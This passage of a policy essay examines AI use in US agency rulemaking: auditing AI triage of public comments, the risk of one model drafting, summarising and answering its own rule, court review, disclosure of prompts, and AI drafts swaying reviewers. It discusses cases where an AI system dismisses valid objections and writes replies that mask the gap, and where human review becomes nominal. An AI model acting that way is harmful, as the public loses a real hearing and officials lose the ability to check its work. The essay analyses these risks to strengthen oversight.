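For example, suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 40 raise a significant point. Its AI finds 38 of these and sets the other 9,962 comments aside. If staff read a random 500 of those set aside, they have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two the AI missed. For a 90% chance, they would have to read about 6,800.

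Ascher suggests two better tests. An agency could run the AI on an old rulemaking and compare the results with its own earlier analysis, or check whether the AI's summary covers comments that staff have separately identified as important. Both tests use comments already known to matter, so staff don't have to search for them among thousands of others. Agencies could also let commenters see and correct the AI's summaries of their submissions.

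Officials could also use AI to avoid criticism. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights policy lawyer quoted by GovExec, warned that they could tell an AI system to ignore comments that mention race or gender. There is no evidence that any agency has done this. In 2025, however, staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to decide which humanities grants involved diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate.

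Commenters can use AI too. Organised campaigns often send thousands of nearly identical letters, which agencies can group by their wording. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* points out that AI can word the same idea in many ways, which makes these letters harder to group. Agencies will probably need AI to keep up, so a ban on their using it for comments would be hard to sustain.

#### One model at every stage

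The greatest risk comes from using the same AI to draft the rule, summarise the comments and write the replies. If it overlooked the effect of cold weather on the valve when drafting the rule, it may also dismiss the engineer's comment as unimportant and write a polite reply that doesn't address the problem. Each document would then appear to confirm the others. Similarly, Michigan's fraud investigators were a poor check on the MIDAS system because many of them used the same faulty wage calculation as the computer.

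DOGE's plan to repeal half of all federal regulations came close to having AI draft policy for people to review. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each comment. At that rate, 30,000 comments would get five minutes in total. A person can read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes, but final rules often run to hundreds of pages.

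Agencies can break this chain without giving up AI. They could use a different model for the comments, tell it to look for the strongest objections, and have a person who did not work on the draft read those objections in full. That person is still needed because a second model may miss some of the same problems as the first.

#### The courts

People harmed by a rule can ask a court to strike it down. American courts reject rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. A judge can find that a cited study doesn't exist, or that the agency never answered a serious objection, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the rule.

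A court would find it much harder to discover that nobody at the agency understood the reasoning. Ascher and Lewis argue that rubber-stamping AI output would be unlawful because the law requires officials to consider the evidence themselves. They also argue that agencies should have to explain and justify the language models they rely on, as they already must with mathematical models. These arguments are reasonable, but Ascher (2026) acknowledges in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that they are untested.

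Such a case would also be hard to bring. Courts generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, and Dooling notes that challengers may not know AI was involved because its text can pass for human writing. Officials have always signed rules that others drafted, and the public has rarely known which employees or contractors wrote them, but people could once assume that somebody had worked through the argument.

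Disclosure would help to close this gap. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a public comment in which Governing for Impact asked an agency whether it had used AI, what prompts it gave, what output it received and how staff checked that output. The prompts may be the most revealing part. "Compare the arguments for keeping and repealing this rule" is a request for advice, while "write a justification for repealing this rule" shows that someone had already decided to repeal it.

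### Whether a draft changes the reviewer's mind

Even an attentive reviewer may judge a policy differently after reading an AI's case for it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested a similar effect in 2023. They had roughly 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it.

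The participants were members of the public writing a short post. The effect on officials could be smaller, because they often know the subject and colleagues may challenge them. But officials also read long drafts under time pressure and are subject to automation bias. A fair test would give some officials an AI draft and others only the evidence, then compare the policies they chose. Until someone does this, an agency could have officials write down their preferred option and reasons before they see a draft, much as doctors can record a diagnosis before seeing the computer's.

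### Where this leaves people in the policy loop

People are in the policy loop in all of these cases, because no rule takes effect until a person or an elected body adopts it. The table shows how much the cases still differ.

| Case | Who started it | Who wrote the text | Who approves it | Did they know AI wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Porto Alegre, water meters** | A councillor | ChatGPT | City council | No |
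| **Kingsland, data centres** | City manager | Mostly ChatGPT, from another county's proposal | City council | No |
| **Transportation Department plan** | Officials | Mostly Gemini | Senior officials, after White House review of significant rules | Department leaders would know, but the public might not |

All three meet the 2016 article's weaker standard, which requires people to approve the rules. Whether they meet the stricter standard, which requires people to initiate the rules, depends on what counts as initiating. Spell decided that Kingsland needed data centre rules, but ChatGPT wrote many of the standards in them. If choosing the subject is enough, an official could meet the stricter standard by asking an AI for rules in one sentence.

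Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Transportation Department, has predicted that people will eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". If people could still stop a rule but no longer had to approve it, they would be on the policy loop rather than in it. An agency could leave officials' powers unchanged and get nearly the same result by sending them more drafts than they can read.
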